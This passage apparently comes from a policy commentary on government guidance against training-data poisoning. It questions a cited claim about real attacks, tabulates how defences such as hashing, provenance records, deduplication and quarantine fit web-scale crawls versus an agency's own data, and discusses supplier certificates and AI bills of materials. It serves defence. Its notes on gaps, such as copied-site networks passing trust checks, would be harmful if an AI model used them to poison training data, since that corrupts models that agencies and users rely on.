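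The revised guidance says earlier joint reporting "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data, and links to the 2025 guidance. That document explains how the attacks work and cites research on them, but doesn't describe any case of an adversary carrying one out. The claim may be true, but the cited document is weak support for it.

Much of the advice suits a dataset that an agency collects itself better than a crawl of billions of pages.

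| Advice | For a web-scale crawl | For an agency's own dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Check hashes | Detects changes after the crawl, not before it | Feasible from the moment of collection |
| Record provenance | Feasible for addresses and dates, rarely for authors | Feasible, including who assigned each label |
| Trust what many sites carry | Feasible, but networks of copied sites pass | Risky where only one honest source exists |
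| Remove near-duplicates | Feasible, but expensive for the largest languages | Feasible |
| Quarantine and test new data | Feasible with software, not with human reviewers | Feasible if users can accept the delay |
| Train several models and compare them | Too expensive for large language models | Feasible for classifiers and some fine-tuning |

An agency that buys its language model has to rely on the supplier for everything in the middle column. The NSA guidance suggests requesting a formal certificate that the training data contains no known compromised material. A supplier could honestly sign one without looking very hard, because it covers only what is known. The 2026 guidance calls for an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a system. If the inventory names the training datasets and their versions, an agency that later learns of a poisoned dataset can at least find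 out which of its models used it.
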